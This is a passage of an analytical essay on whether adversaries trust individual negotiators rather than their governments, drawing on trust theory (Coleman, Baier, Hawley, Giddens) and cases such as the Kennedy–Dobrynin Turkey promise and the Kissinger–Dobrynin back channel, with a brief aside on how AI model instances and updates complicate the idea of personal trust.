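# Personal rapport and individual reputation of negotiators as a source of trust

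## Trust in a person and trust in an institution

Personal trust is the willingness to depend on a particular individual because of who that person is and how they have behaved. Institutional trust is the willingness to depend on an office, organisation or procedure, whoever staffs it. The two usually occur together, as when a patient trusts both the doctor and the hospital. But adversaries, including governments and armed movements, have sometimes relied on a particular envoy, mediator, inspector or scientist while refusing to rely on the government or organisation behind that person. A related question has begun to arise about AI systems, which people bargain with and grow used to, while the companies that make them copy, update and withdraw them.

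A negotiator speaks for a principal, meaning a government, movement or company, which can overrule the negotiator, withhold information or dismiss him or her. An envoy may sincerely promise that his government will pull back its guns, and the government may still leave them where they are. The diplomatic cases therefore seem odd, because it is unclear why an adversary would trust the envoy at all.

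The sociologist James Coleman's paper *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, from the early 1980s, retells the story of a Norwegian shipowner who telephoned the London merchant bank Hambros on a Friday afternoon. An Amsterdam shipyard would not release his vessel without £200,000 in cash. The Hambros manager sent a telex to a bank in Amsterdam, which put the money at the yard's disposal within minutes, and nobody signed anything. The Amsterdam bank would not have trusted the shipowner directly, but it trusted Hambros, which knew him. Coleman concludes that such a go-between needs a great deal of information about the party to be trusted and a very good name with the party asked to trust.

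An envoy knows his own government better than the adversary ever will, and the adversary may think well of him. But Hambros would have had to repay the Amsterdam bank if the shipowner had defaulted, which makes it what Coleman calls a guarantor. An envoy can rarely compensate the other side for its losses. He is closer to Coleman's advisor, who risks only the credibility of his advice. He is also handicapped by working for the party he vouches for, so the remaining question is how far the adversary can rely on an employee's word about his employer.

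### Trust and reliance

Relying on someone means acting on the assumption that they will behave as expected, and people rely on many others whom they do not trust. The University of St Andrews, in its account of the philosopher Katherine Hawley's work, gives the example of a friend who cannot help spreading gossip. People can rely on this friend to leak a secret, but if the friend kept quiet for once, nobody would say that this betrayed their trust.

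The moral philosopher Annette Baier argues in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trusting someone, unlike merely relying on them, means depending on their good will. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because his habits had nothing to do with them. Someone who trusts can be harmed if the other person's good will runs out, so Baier first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". She allows that trust usually comes mixed with other things. For example, a customer may rely on a shopkeeper's love of profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves, and also trust him to wish his customers no harm.

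Baier also proposes that trust is a three-part relation, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C and gives B some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to her, even if she meant well. In negotiation, what is entrusted is usually small. An adversary might trust an envoy to carry a message unaltered, to keep a confidence, or to admit that his government has not yet made up its mind. The envoy can do all of this without wanting the adversary to win. Baier counts enemies among the people we trust, since soldiers who raise a white flag trust the other side not to shoot.

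Even so, good will is an awkward test of trust between negotiators, and Hawley's account does not require it. According to *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that reliance becomes trust when the person trusted has made a commitment, whatever his motives. A colleague who always brings too much lunch to work may be a dependable source of leftovers, but relying on him for them is not trust, because he has not committed to providing them. Hawley's account fits diplomacy better than Baier's, since an envoy may detest the people opposite him and still consider himself bound by what he has told them.

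It also shows that an envoy makes two kinds of commitment. He can keep a promise to report truthfully by himself, but only his government can keep a promise about what it will do. When a deal collapses in the envoy's own capital, the other side has lost something, yet the envoy may have betrayed no one. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that philosophers have often credited Baier with the idea that every breach of trust is a betrayal, when she wrote only that people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down". Her looser wording is useful here because an adversary who can tell a dishonest envoy from one who was overruled may go on dealing with the second.

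Distrust also differs from a mere lack of reliance. A government may decline to rely on a foreign ministry because the ministry is slow or divided, without thinking it deceitful.

Whether anyone can trust a ministry in the full sense is disputed. Hawley doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups. Matthew Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, concedes that her arguments shift the burden of proof to those who want to keep the idea of trust in groups, and tries to meet it. *Trusting groups* proposes that to trust someone is to rely on them because one thinks well of how they reason about what to do, and especially of their commitments. Institutional trust as defined above requires only a willingness to depend, so it is possible on either view. But if Hawley was right, an individual negotiator gives the other side a party capable of being trustworthy, which no office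 could.

### Rapport, reputation and office

Rapport and reputation can each make an adversary willing to depend on a person. Rapport is ease and mutual understanding that two people build through direct contact, and neither can pass it on to a third. Reputation is what third parties believe about someone based on his past conduct, and it reaches people who have never met him. A negotiator who has spent forty evenings with his counterpart has rapport with that one man, which his successor does not inherit. A mediator who dealt fairly in three earlier wars has a reputation even among strangers. Reputation also gives its owner something to lose, at least as long as he cannot drop a ruined name and start again under a new one.

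The best-known division of the sources of trust in sociology comes from Lynne Zucker's "Production of Trust" (1986), a study of the American economy between 1840 and 1920 that Bachmann and Zaheer reprint in *Landmark Papers on Trust*. Zucker distinguishes three kinds of trust. Process-based trust grows out of past exchanges, whether experienced directly or heard about. Characteristics-based trust rests on who somebody is, for instance on a shared family, faith or ethnic background. Institution-based trust rests on formal structures such as professional licences. Zucker used the same division with Schilke, Wiedenfels and colleagues in *Interorganizational trust production contingent on product and performance uncertainty* (2017), which adds that different degrees of uncertainty call for different bases of trust.

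Zucker's process-based trust covers both rapport and reputation. Combining them may do little harm when studying firms that trade with one another, but for envoys it hides whether the trust would have survived a change of personnel on the other side, which is what one most wants to know. Her definition of trust is also hard to apply to adversaries. Guido Möllering (2005) explains in *Understanding Trust from the Perspective of Sociological Neoinstitutionalism* that Zucker defines trust as a set of expectations shared by everyone in an exchange, so people can trust only those who share their expectations. Adversaries often share few expectations beyond the customs of diplomacy.

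The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann discussed personal trust and system trust in separate chapters of *Trust and Power*. *Trust in the face of uncertainty*, which draws on him, relates trust between persons to the other's freedom to act one way or another, and trust in a system to performance and reliability. It adds that people probably experience the two so differently that researchers should not combine them in one empirical study. A series of American surveys reproduced by Coleman, covering roughly 1966 to 1980, did not clearly separate the two. They asked respondents how much confidence they had in the "people running" major companies, Congress, the military and other institutions. Confidence fell in seven of the nine, but the wording leaves it unclear whether Americans had lost faith in the institutions or in whoever was then in charge.

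Scholars disagree about whether personal or institutional trust matters more. Mark Granovetter held that social relations, rather than contracts or authority structures, "are mainly responsible" for trust in economic life, though Susan Shapiro (1987), in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, complains that he never defined trust. Möllering thinks much of sociology concentrates on systems and pays too little attention to the people who trust and are trustworthy. Christian Morgner (2013), in *Trust and Confidence*, observes that scholars have written little about how personal and system trust interlink, overlap or work against each other. The two work against each other when, for example, a trusted envoy represents a distrusted government.

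### When trust pays

Coleman treats the decision to trust as a bet. Let P be the probability that the other party acts in good faith, G the gain if he does, and L the loss if he does not. Trust pays on average when P × G is larger than (1 − P) × L. Coleman writes the condition as odds, P/(1 − P) > L/G, which rearranges to

P > L/(G + L).

Suppose two hostile states face each other across a line, and one can pull its artillery back first on an envoy's assurance that the other will do the same. It gains 10 units of security if the assurance holds and loses 30 if it fails. To justify pulling back, the probability that the assurance holds must therefore be at least 30/(10 + 30), or 0.75.

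Because the envoy speaks for a government, P now depends on both whether his message accurately reports what the government intends and whether the government then sticks to it. Suppose the adversary knows nothing about the envoy and sees a 50 per cent chance that the message is sincere, and an 80 per cent chance that the government will carry out a sincere promise. If an insincere message always ends in betrayal, P is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, far below the threshold, and pulling back has an expected loss of 14. With an envoy whose messages the adversary believes 95 times in 100, P rises to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and pulling back becomes barely worthwhile, with an expected gain of 0.4.

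An inspection regime lowers the threshold that P must exceed. Suppose the envoy is still unknown and P is still 0.4, but inspectors watch the line and report any gun that stays in place or comes back, so the first state can return its own guns before it suffers much. If this early warning cuts L from 30 to 5, the threshold falls to 5/15, or one third, which is below 0.4. Inspection may also raise P, since a government that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat. By Baier's test, though, that increase reflects reliance on the other side's fear of exposure, not trust.

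The example also shows that an envoy's honesty may not be enough. If his government carries out its sincere promises only 70 per cent of the time, P cannot rise above 0.7, which is below the threshold, even when the adversary believes everything he says. Being truthful removes doubt about the message, but to remove doubt about the government he also needs influence at home, or a principal who values him as a channel and knows that disowning him once would end his usefulness. Trusting a negotiator therefore depends partly on judging his standing in his own capital, which an adversary who admires his character may still misjudge.

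Coleman notes that P is often the quantity people know least about of the three, so they look for information that will move their estimate well above or below the threshold. Rapport and reputation are two sources of that information. Inspection also depends on trust, because inspectors lower L only for a government that believes their reports. Möllering stresses that an institution cannot be a source of trust unless people trust the institution itself.

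The economist Oliver Williamson made a more basic complaint, that rational-choice theorists such as Coleman describe calculation and should not call it trust. Möllering thinks he has a point, and holds that trust always takes a leap of faith beyond whatever the reasons support. The complaint is fair about the word "trust", because the inequality gives the same result for a trusted friend and a well-understood blackmailer with the same P. But the inequality can be used to separate what a person contributes from what satellites, monitors and guarantees contribute.

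### Giddens on systems and their representatives

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens (1990) explains in *The Consequences of Modernity* how people who cannot check a system come to trust it through the people they meet. He starts with disembedding, the process by which modern life lifts social relations out of local settings and rebuilds them across large distances in time and space. This happens through two mechanisms, which he calls abstract systems. Symbolic tokens, chiefly money, can be exchanged regardless of who holds them. Expert systems are the bodies of technical and professional knowledge that organise people's surroundings. Giddens climbs the stairs of his house without fear, for example, though he knows almost nothing about how architects and builders make a staircase hold. He trusts the knowledge they apply more than those particular people.

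Giddens argues that people need trust because they lack information. Nobody would need to trust a person whose actions were always visible and whose thoughts were transparent. He defines trust as confidence in the reliability of a person or system for a given set of outcomes. This confidence expresses faith either in another person's integrity or love, or in the correctness of principles one doesn't understand.

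Giddens disagrees on one point with Luhmann, who in later work used the word "trust" only for cases where someone weighs the alternatives and knowingly takes a risk, as the buyer of a used car does. Luhmann called everything else "confidence", such as the expectation that cars will not suddenly leave the road and hit one on a Sunday walk. Giddens replies that trust is usually a more continuous state and seldom involves a conscious choice. His view is persuasive for everyday reliance on things like staircases, but negotiators are nearly always in the used-car buyer's position, because they know they can walk away.

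Giddens then separates facework commitments, which people sustain in each other's presence, from faceless commitments, which tie them to abstract systems. The two meet at access points, where lay people encounter a system's representatives, such as in a surgery, courtroom or aircraft cabin. Encounters with a dentist or travel agent someone has used for many years can take on some of the qualities of friendship. Most encounters are brief, however, and much then depends on the representative's demeanour, such as a judge's gravity or a doctor's solemnity. Giddens suspects that an air crew's studied calm probably reassures passengers as much as any number of safety statistics.

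Representatives take this trouble because laypeople need reassurance about both the individual in front of them and the arcane knowledge behind that individual. Everyone understands that they are really trusting the system, but the access point also reminds them that fallible people operate it. Professionals therefore guard the boundary between what Erving Goffman called frontstage and backstage. Some of their work needs quiet and special equipment, but they also prefer clients not to see how often experts make mistakes or how much luck enters into skilled work. Patients who knew of every error in the wards, for example, would trust the staff less.

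Systems are therefore most vulnerable at their access points. A householder whose repairmen keep failing to fix the heating may learn to do it herself, and an investor who loses money on a stockbroker's advice may give up shares. Meeting in person also matters to people who work inside systems. Giddens quotes Deirdre Boden on the businessman who asks when someone will be in New York and the academics who cross continents to read fifteen-minute papers. In her view, they all need to see the whites of the eyes of "colleagues and enemies alike", although theorists of face-to-face diplomacy still disagree about what an adversary can learn from a face.

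An ambassador is an access point of a foreign ministry, and a chief inspector is one of an inspectorate. But Giddens built his account around patients and airline passengers, and it is weaker when the two parties are adversaries. The laypeople he describes are already disposed to trust, because school has taught them to respect technical knowledge and daily life gives them few ways to opt out. An adversary has been taught to distrust the other side, and may distrust both the institution and its representative. In that case, an envoy's composure and courtesy do little to build trust, and may even reduce it if the adversary takes them as signs of good training.

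The doubts also differ. The passenger wonders whether the airline is competent but assumes it does not want her dead. A government facing an enemy's foreign ministry may have no doubts about its competence, but fears that the ministry will do exactly what its masters intend. Showing professional reliability does not ease that fear. Faith in probity would, and Giddens defines that as faith in a person. Yet in his scheme, people trust the person at the access point because they trust the system behind that person. In the cases that follow, if the usual accounts of them are right, the other side trusted the person but not the system, and Giddens does not explain where that trust came from.

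### Four questions for each case

Stories about trusted envoys tend to come from the envoys themselves or from colleagues who liked them, and a successful outcome makes the character of everyone involved look better. Four questions help to test such a story.

1. What did the person supply that the office could not? If any competent holder of the post would have carried the same messages or written the same report, the trust was institutional.
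2. What reason did the other side have to rely on this person? It might have been rapport, reputation, a belief in his influence at home, or a hold over him that had little to do with trust.
3. What else explains the outcome? Exhaustion, a shift in military fortunes, money or outside pressure can bring adversaries to terms whoever sits between them.
4. What happened when the person left? If the arrangement carried on under a successor, either it never depended on him or the trust had moved into an institution. If it broke down, personal trust becomes a likelier explanation, though other things may have changed in the same month.

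Applying the last of these questions to AI requires some definitions, because an AI system can leave in ways that a person cannot. A conversational AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights (a very large set of numbers that training sets), the text it receives and usually some deliberate randomness. Anyone who holds the weights can copy them exactly. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own conversation and any memory that the company attaches to it. Thousands of instances may run at once, and what a user types to one does not reach the others unless the company arranges it. A version is one fixed state of a model. An update replaces that version with another, which may behave differently under the same name. When a human envoy leaves the room, their body, memory and name leave together. With an AI system, the conversation can end while the weights stay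 in use, or the weights can change overnight while the name and saved conversations remain.

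## Kissinger and Dobrynin: a private channel between Washington and Moscow

Anatoly Dobrynin was the Soviet ambassador in Washington from 1962 to 1986. He dealt privately with two Americans who were unusually close to a president: Robert Kennedy, during the Cuban missile crisis, and Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, from 1969. Historians now have both Soviet and American accounts of his conversations with each man, and the accounts do not always match.

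### The promise on Turkey

On the evening of Saturday 27 October 1962, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, asked Dobrynin to come to the Justice Department. Work on the Soviet nuclear missile bases in Cuba was continuing, and that day a missile had shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane over the island, killing its pilot.

Dobrynin reported the conversation in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962). Robert Kennedy offered to lift the naval quarantine and give assurances against an invasion of Cuba if the Soviet Union stopped building the bases and made the weapons unusable under international control. Dobrynin then asked about the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey. Kennedy replied that the president was ready to withdraw those too and needed four to five months, but could say nothing about it in public.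 NATO had formally decided to put the missiles there, Kennedy explained, and the alliance would split if the president announced their removal on his own.

Khrushchev agreed the next day to take his missiles out of Cuba. On 29 October Dobrynin brought Kennedy a letter from Khrushchev that put the understanding on Turkey in writing, and on 30 October Kennedy made him take it back. According to the *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin to the USSR Foreign Ministry* (1962), Kennedy feared that such a letter might surface years later and wreck his political career. He could offer only his word as a guarantee. Dobrynin took the letter back without waiting for instructions because he thought a refusal would weaken the promise.

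Moscow had several reasons to rely on a promise it could not show to anyone. Robert Kennedy reminded Dobrynin that the president had kept an earlier oral promise to Khrushchev to withdraw some American troops from Thailand. He named two people who could confirm the understanding, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and the Soviet specialist Llewellyn Thompson. Dobrynin also had little cause to doubt that Kennedy spoke for the White House, since he was the president's brother and went straight back to him after the meeting on the 27th. In Coleman's terms, the probability that the promise would be kept (P) was high. The potential loss if it was broken (L) was low because the Jupiters were already obsolete, and Khrushchev later called the promise "symbolic" for that reason.

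Both sides had reason to keep quiet. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, recalled in a memoir excerpted by the National Security Archive that any Soviet reference to the assurance would have cancelled it. Moscow could embarrass the president by disclosing it.

Rapport had little to do with any of this. In commentary that the Archive reprints, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein note that earlier meetings between Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin had sometimes turned into shouting matches. Kennedy recorded in his *Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy* (1962) that, four days before the promise, he had confronted Dobrynin over an assurance given some six weeks earlier that there were no long-range missiles in Cuba. Dobrynin maintained afterwards that his own government had not told him about them. Kennedy continued to use him as a channel, whether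 or not he believed this.

The American documents were less reliable than the spoken promise. In his *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962), Robert Kennedy wrote that he had ruled out any quid pro quo, and someone struck out by hand the sentence that mentioned four or five months. In his account of the meeting on the 30th, the National Security Archive's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962), he again denied any deal and wrote that Dobrynin agreed there was none. Theodore Sorensen, who edited Kennedy's posthumous book on the crisis, admitted in 1989, after Dobrynin prodded him, that he had cut a "very explicit" reference to the bargain. The United States nevertheless removed the Jupiter missiles from Turkey in April 1963.

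Kennedy was reliable on the point that mattered, but not accurate about everything. He told Dobrynin on the 27th that only two or three people in Washington knew of the offer besides himself and his brother, but Bundy counted nine people in the room where the president approved it.

### How the Channel worked

Nixon told Dobrynin in February 1969 that he wanted a direct line from the White House to the Soviet leaders, and Kissinger handled the American end of it. Kissinger explains in his *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* that Nixon had no patience with clearing policy through several departments. Nixon also wanted progress on one issue to depend on progress on others, which the State Department opposed. The State Department released the volume, more than a thousand pages of Kissinger's and Dobrynin's records, in 2007 after the Russian Foreign Ministry opened its files.

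William Rogers, the secretary of state, was the most conspicuous person excluded from the Channel. *Kissinger Conspired with Soviet Ambassador to Keep Secretary of State in the Dark* (Burr, 2007) describes a meeting in February 1972 at which Kissinger told Dobrynin what Rogers did and did not know about relations with Moscow, so that Dobrynin would not give anything away when he saw Rogers. Dobrynin called it a "unique situation" in his report. The secrecy extended to Kissinger's own staff. The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Military Buildup in Cuba and Crisis in Jordan* includes a note from August 1970 in which an aide reminds Kissinger that Helmut Sonnenfeldt, one of his Soviet experts, knew nothing about the exchanges. Kissinger's foreword credits Sonnenfeldt with drafting many of the messages sent through the Channel, so he must have become involved later.

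The two men usually met in the Map Room, on the ground floor of the White House residence, with no note-takers. Their talks were fairly general until January 1971, when they began to negotiate in detail, and eventually they met or spoke by telephone almost daily. For messages between Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, Kissinger's staff wrote a draft, Kissinger edited it and Nixon reviewed it. Kissinger or Dobrynin then delivered the text and explained it as needed, which was not possible over the Moscow–Washington hotline. Kissinger also held what he called "thinking out loud" sessions, which let Moscow study an idea before it became a proposal.

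Kissinger also used the channel to deliver warnings. In late September 1969 he told Dobrynin that the train was leaving the station, referring to Vietnam. Nixon and Kissinger then ordered a secret, low-level alert of American forces to jar the Soviet leaders into helping. According to Burr, the Soviets never mentioned the alert to the administration.

### Cienfuegos, 1970

In September 1970, Washington concluded that the Soviet Union was building a submarine base at Cienfuegos, Cuba. This threatened the 1962 understanding, under which Moscow kept nuclear missiles off the island and Washington did not invade it. Kissinger described what followed in a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger) to President Nixon*.

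Kissinger and Dobrynin met on the morning of 25 September to discuss a possible summit, and Cuba did not come up. Later that day the Pentagon released details of the base there, which Burr describes as a press officer's mistake. When the two men met again in the afternoon, Kissinger said that Washington knew perfectly well there was a base, but had pretended in public to be unsure so that Moscow could withdraw without a confrontation. He said the United States would treat the affair as a training exercise if the ships left, especially the submarine tender, but would view continued construction with the "utmost gravity". Dobrynin asked whether Washington thought Moscow had broken the 1962 understanding. Kissinger said it had, but called the question legalistic.

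Moscow replied quickly, but Dobrynin had to hold the answer until Nixon and Kissinger returned from a tour of Europe. On 6 October he delivered a note in which the Soviet government said it was doing nothing in Cuba that contradicted the understanding and would keep to it if Washington did. He added that Soviet submarines might still call at Cuban ports, though not in an operational capacity. Kissinger worried that the word "base" was ambiguous, so on 9 October he gave Dobrynin a note listing what the United States would count as one. Dobrynin objected only to the point about communications facilities and promised that the Soviet news agency Tass would publicly deny any plan for a base. When Dobrynin began to say that the Cuban situation was unclear, Kissinger told him they should not kid themselves.

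Kissinger could then tell Nixon that the two governments appeared to have settled the matter without a public confrontation. The settlement required little trust, because Washington had discovered the construction without Soviet help and could check whether the tender left. Kissinger said as much when he told Dobrynin that the United States would judge Soviet actions by its own note. The Channel's privacy let Moscow back down without admitting that it had built anything, but any discreet official with Nixon's authority could probably have offered that privacy.

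### The arms deadlock, 1971

The formal strategic arms talks (SALT) had stalled over whether to limit only defensive missiles or offensive ones as well. On 9 January 1971 Kissinger suggested a compromise to Dobrynin that combined a separate agreement on anti-ballistic missile defences with a freeze on deploying land-based intercontinental missiles. He also offered new terms on Berlin, where Moscow wanted an agreement more than Washington did.

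Dobrynin analysed the offer for his ministry in a cable of 14 February, which Burr summarises. He thought that Nixon and Kissinger wanted to reach agreement in principle through the Channel, then leave the details to the ordinary diplomats. He also noticed that Kissinger avoided details, for fear of being "caught flat-footed" without expert help. In May the two governments agreed to negotiate both kinds of limits together. The official delegations resumed work on the text, and a year later Nixon and Brezhnev signed a treaty on missile defences and a five-year freeze on offensive weapons in Moscow.

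In the 1971 agreement, Kissinger at first accepted that submarine-launched missiles would stay outside the freeze, a mistake that caused serious trouble later and took until the Moscow summit to repair. Burr blames the secrecy, because Dobrynin could consult Foreign Ministry experts who knew about the talks, while Kissinger would not consult the State Department's experts. Kissinger denies that he negotiated alone. He estimates that regular government channels handled at least 90 per cent of the SALT negotiations, and says that the interdepartmental panel on verification met more than fifty times in Nixon's first term. Those meetings would have given him the options and the numbers. But he could not ask the panel what was wrong with a particular concession, since most of its members did not know he was about to make it.

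Other pressures pushed the two governments towards the summit. Kissinger's secret visit to Beijing in July 1971 alarmed Moscow, and by his own account Soviet-American relations moved quickly once Nixon had announced it. Brezhnev also needed the West German parliament to ratify West Germany's treaty with Moscow, which it would not do without an agreement on Berlin.

### Two records of the same meetings

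Before 2007, historians had mostly Kissinger's version of the Channel. Dobrynin's reports are usually longer than Kissinger's, and for some meetings they are the only record. Burr compares the two men's accounts of several meetings.

| Meeting | Kissinger's record | Dobrynin's record |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September 1970, on Cienfuegos | Kissinger spoke of a "turning point" and of "maximum deception" | Has neither phrase |
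| 22 December 1970, over lunch | The lunch was "cordial" | Kissinger was on the defensive and became "noticeably agitated" |
| 9 January 1971, on arms and Berlin | Leaves out the American electoral timetable | Kissinger said that only 1971 realistically remained for settling major issues |
| 19 July 1971, on China | Dobrynin asked for a briefing | Kissinger raised China himself, impatient for questions |

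Burr doubts that Dobrynin, a careful reporter, would have left out Kissinger's threats over Cienfuegos, and suspects that Kissinger added them to his own account to please Nixon. Kissinger, for his part, did not remember some of the warnings Dobrynin claimed to have given him, and thought Dobrynin wrote at length partly to show his superiors that he had carried out his instructions. Both explanations are plausible, and together they imply that each government got an account slightly more combative than the conversation itself.

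The discrepancies in these four cases concern tone, emphasis and who raised a subject. As for what they had settled, Kissinger and Dobrynin each wrote later that they had no disputes during the negotiations over what either had said before. They were friends by then and had reason to think well of their work, but such a dispute would have been hard to hide in 380 documents from two archives.

### Trust in Kissinger or in his access to Nixon

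Five months after the Channel opened, Dobrynin gave Moscow his opinion of Kissinger in a *Memorandum of conversation of the Ambassador of the USSR A.F. Dobrynin with Kissinger* (1969). He found Kissinger clever, erudite and "extremely vain", with a habit of boasting about his influence. Kissinger had told him that only two people in Washington, Nixon and Kissinger himself, could say at any moment what American policy was. Dobrynin added that he and Kissinger had established a pretty good personal relationship.

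Most of the assessment, however, concerns Kissinger's position. Dobrynin reported that all foreign policy material, including intelligence, reached the president through Kissinger, that Nixon saw him more often than any other aide, and that he behaved more freely in front of the president than Lyndon Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow had. State Department officials told Dobrynin that Nixon would most probably reject a proposal if "Henry" opposed it. Dobrynin also guessed that Kissinger used the Channel to strengthen himself with Nixon. He therefore advised Moscow to use it more to get Soviet views to the president, while warning that Kissinger's influence was commanding only "for now". Dobrynin's confidence rested on Kissinger's access to Nixon, and he would presumably have transferred it to Rogers if Rogers had won their struggle for influence over the president.

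Dobrynin also used what he heard in confidence. In December 1970 Kissinger hinted to him on Nixon's behalf that Soviet leaders should not receive Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely Democratic candidate for president. Dobrynin accurately reported the request Kissinger had entrusted to him. But he had not promised to help, and he advised Moscow that it was "all the more fitting" to receive Muskie, since such visits could put pressure on Nixon.

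Dobrynin's familiarity with Kissinger also did not make him a good judge of what Nixon would do. On 5 May 1972, after another talk with Kissinger, Dobrynin concluded that Nixon's wish for a successful summit was holding him back from serious military measures against North Vietnam. Three days later Nixon announced that he would mine its harbours. The summit went ahead anyway. Kissinger says Moscow needed it as a counterweight to Nixon's visit to Beijing and still had the West German treaties to protect.

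The evidence of personal trust is better on the American side. Dobrynin did not make Soviet policy, and Kissinger places him at "a considerable remove" from the decisions he carried out. His value therefore depended heavily on whether he reported accurately in both directions, and Kissinger judged him reliable within the discretion his government allowed him. Yet when Dobrynin was away, his deputy Yuli Vorontsov took his place, as in August 1970 and during the India–Pakistan war of December 1971. The channel stayed open even after a bad meeting during that war, in which Kissinger blamed Moscow for India's attack and Vorontsov asked what it had to do with Soviet-American relations.

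### October 1973

By the time Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, Kissinger had become secretary of state, so he no longer had to bypass the State Department. Transcripts of his telephone calls with Dobrynin, which the National Security Archive has published, cover the most dangerous day, 24 October. That morning a ceasefire was failing and Israeli troops were encircling Egypt's Third Army. Kissinger rang Dobrynin at 9.45 to assure him that the United States was playing no games and would put pressure on the Israelis. At 10.10 he said that an American attaché would go to the Israeli army to make sure it was not attacking.

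That evening Brezhnev sent an ambiguous letter, which Kissinger read as a threat to send Soviet forces unilaterally. At a White House meeting that night, he put American forces on alert without warning Moscow. The Politburo took this as a breach of faith. On 26 October Dobrynin told Nixon's chief of staff, Alexander Haig, that its members were very upset because the Americans had created an "artificial crisis" without consulting them.

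After four years of friendly conversation with Dobrynin, Kissinger still assumed the worst about a letter from Moscow and did not telephone him before the alert. Their relationship may have helped afterwards. Dobrynin calmed down during the call with Haig and thanked him for trying to keep the personal relationship strong. On 29 October Kissinger rang to apologise for a Pentagon announcement about an aircraft carrier, and on 1 November he and Dobrynin were proposing countries to each other for a United Nations peacekeeping force.

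### Empathy or a weak foundation

Daniel Stackhouse makes the strongest claim for the relationship in *Detente or Razryadka?* (2013), a doctoral dissertation on the telephone transcripts from 1969 to 1977. He argues that whatever progress the superpowers made came largely from the empathy and trust that developed between Kissinger and Dobrynin. He gives them partial credit for the arms agreements of 1972, the rise in Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union, the end of American involvement in Vietnam and the ceasefire of 1973. The two governments understood détente, the relaxation of tensions between them, differently. Americans expected Moscow to change its conduct at home and in the developing world, while the Russian word, *razryadka*, covered only dealings between states. In Stackhouse's view, the two men could bridge many such differences because each had learned how the other's side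 thought.

The transcripts are good evidence that Kissinger and Dobrynin got on. In May 1973 Dobrynin offered to sing "Happy Birthday" down the telephone, and that August Kissinger called him a personal friend. But diplomats also banter as part of their job, and Stackhouse himself lists larger causes of détente, among them nuclear parity and the rise of economic rivals in Western Europe and Japan. The transcripts of one friendly pair cannot show that empathy made the difference. That would take a case where interests favoured a deal but two cold or hostile negotiators failed to reach it.

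The historian Richard Moss sees a more limited role for the Channel. In a talk for the Nixon Foundation (2017), he called Dobrynin's part in improving relations essential, and in *Nixon's Back Channel to Moscow* he argues that private contacts worked as a safety valve and gave the participants a personal stake in better relations. But he considers such contacts a weak foundation for lasting détente, and thinks they worked best when they supplemented ordinary diplomacy instead of replacing it.

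Kissinger's account of the Channel's decline supports Moss. While officials did not know about it, they had a reason to offer workable compromises, because nobody wanted to be blamed for a failed negotiation. Once they realised that Kissinger would step in to break deadlocks, the departments took extreme positions and left him to make the concessions. By the start of Nixon's second term, he writes, the Channel was breaking down, and he calls it "not a precedent for the future". The agreements lasted longer than the Channel, and later presidents observed the freeze on offensive weapons even after it had expired, including some who had campaigned against it.

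### After Kissinger

Kissinger left office in January 1977, when Jimmy Carter became president. Dobrynin stayed, with the same experience and reputation. In a tribute on the centenary of Dobrynin's birth, the National Security Archive (2019) acknowledges that the back channel did not function under Carter or Ronald Reagan, but maintains that Dobrynin remained a trustworthy link to the Soviet leadership.

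In March 1977 Dobrynin warned Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, that the Politburo would reject the deep cuts in strategic weapons Vance was about to propose in Moscow. It would see them as lopsided and as a retreat from terms Brezhnev had been ready to sign. Vance went anyway, the Politburo rejected the proposal, and relations began a long decline. Dobrynin's information was as good as ever, but he no longer had a counterpart who could take it straight to the president and get the policy changed. This suggests that the Channel had depended on Kissinger's position at least as much as on Dobrynin's character. By the time Dobrynin went home in 1986 to head the Communist Party's International Department, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev were dealing with each other in person.

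### Personal envoys since 2025

Both governments returned to personal envoys in 2025. Donald Trump used Steve Witkoff, an old friend and New York property developer with no diplomatic background. Witkoff flew to Moscow that February and met Vladimir Putin several more times that year. Putin used Kirill Dmitriev, a financier who runs Russia's sovereign wealth fund. In November, Axios reported on a 28-point plan for ending the war in Ukraine that came out of talks between Witkoff and Dmitriev. European governments complained that nobody had consulted them.

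Critics of the arrangement have focused on what professional diplomats would have added. NBC News reported in May 2025 that Witkoff had relied on Kremlin interpreters in meetings with Putin, and Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador in Moscow, objected that this put Witkoff at a disadvantage. In November Bloomberg published a transcript of a call in which Witkoff advised Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov on how Putin should present a peace plan to Trump. Some members of Congress wanted Witkoff dismissed, but Trump defended the call as normal negotiating. Witkoff's supporters value him because he clearly has the president's ear, which is also why Dobrynin valued Kissinger. Kissinger also coached a Russian on how to handle an American when he told Dobrynin what Rogers knew. But Dobrynin was a career diplomat backed by a ministry's experts, and Kissinger drew on years of interdepartmental studies,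 whereas Witkoff and Dmitriev came to diplomacy from business.

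## Reagan and Gorbachev: what meeting face to face can and cannot establish

When an envoy makes a promise, the other side may doubt that his government will stand behind it. That doubt shrinks when heads of government meet, because each can commit his state and observe the other directly. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met at four summits: Geneva in November 1985, Reykjavik in October 1986, Washington in December 1987 and Moscow in May and June 1988. In Washington they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a whole class of missiles. The international relations scholars Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes treat their relationship as a leading example of trust between enemies. Records from the time, many of them Soviet, show what the two leaders said about each other before they knew how events would turn out.

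### Geneva, 1985

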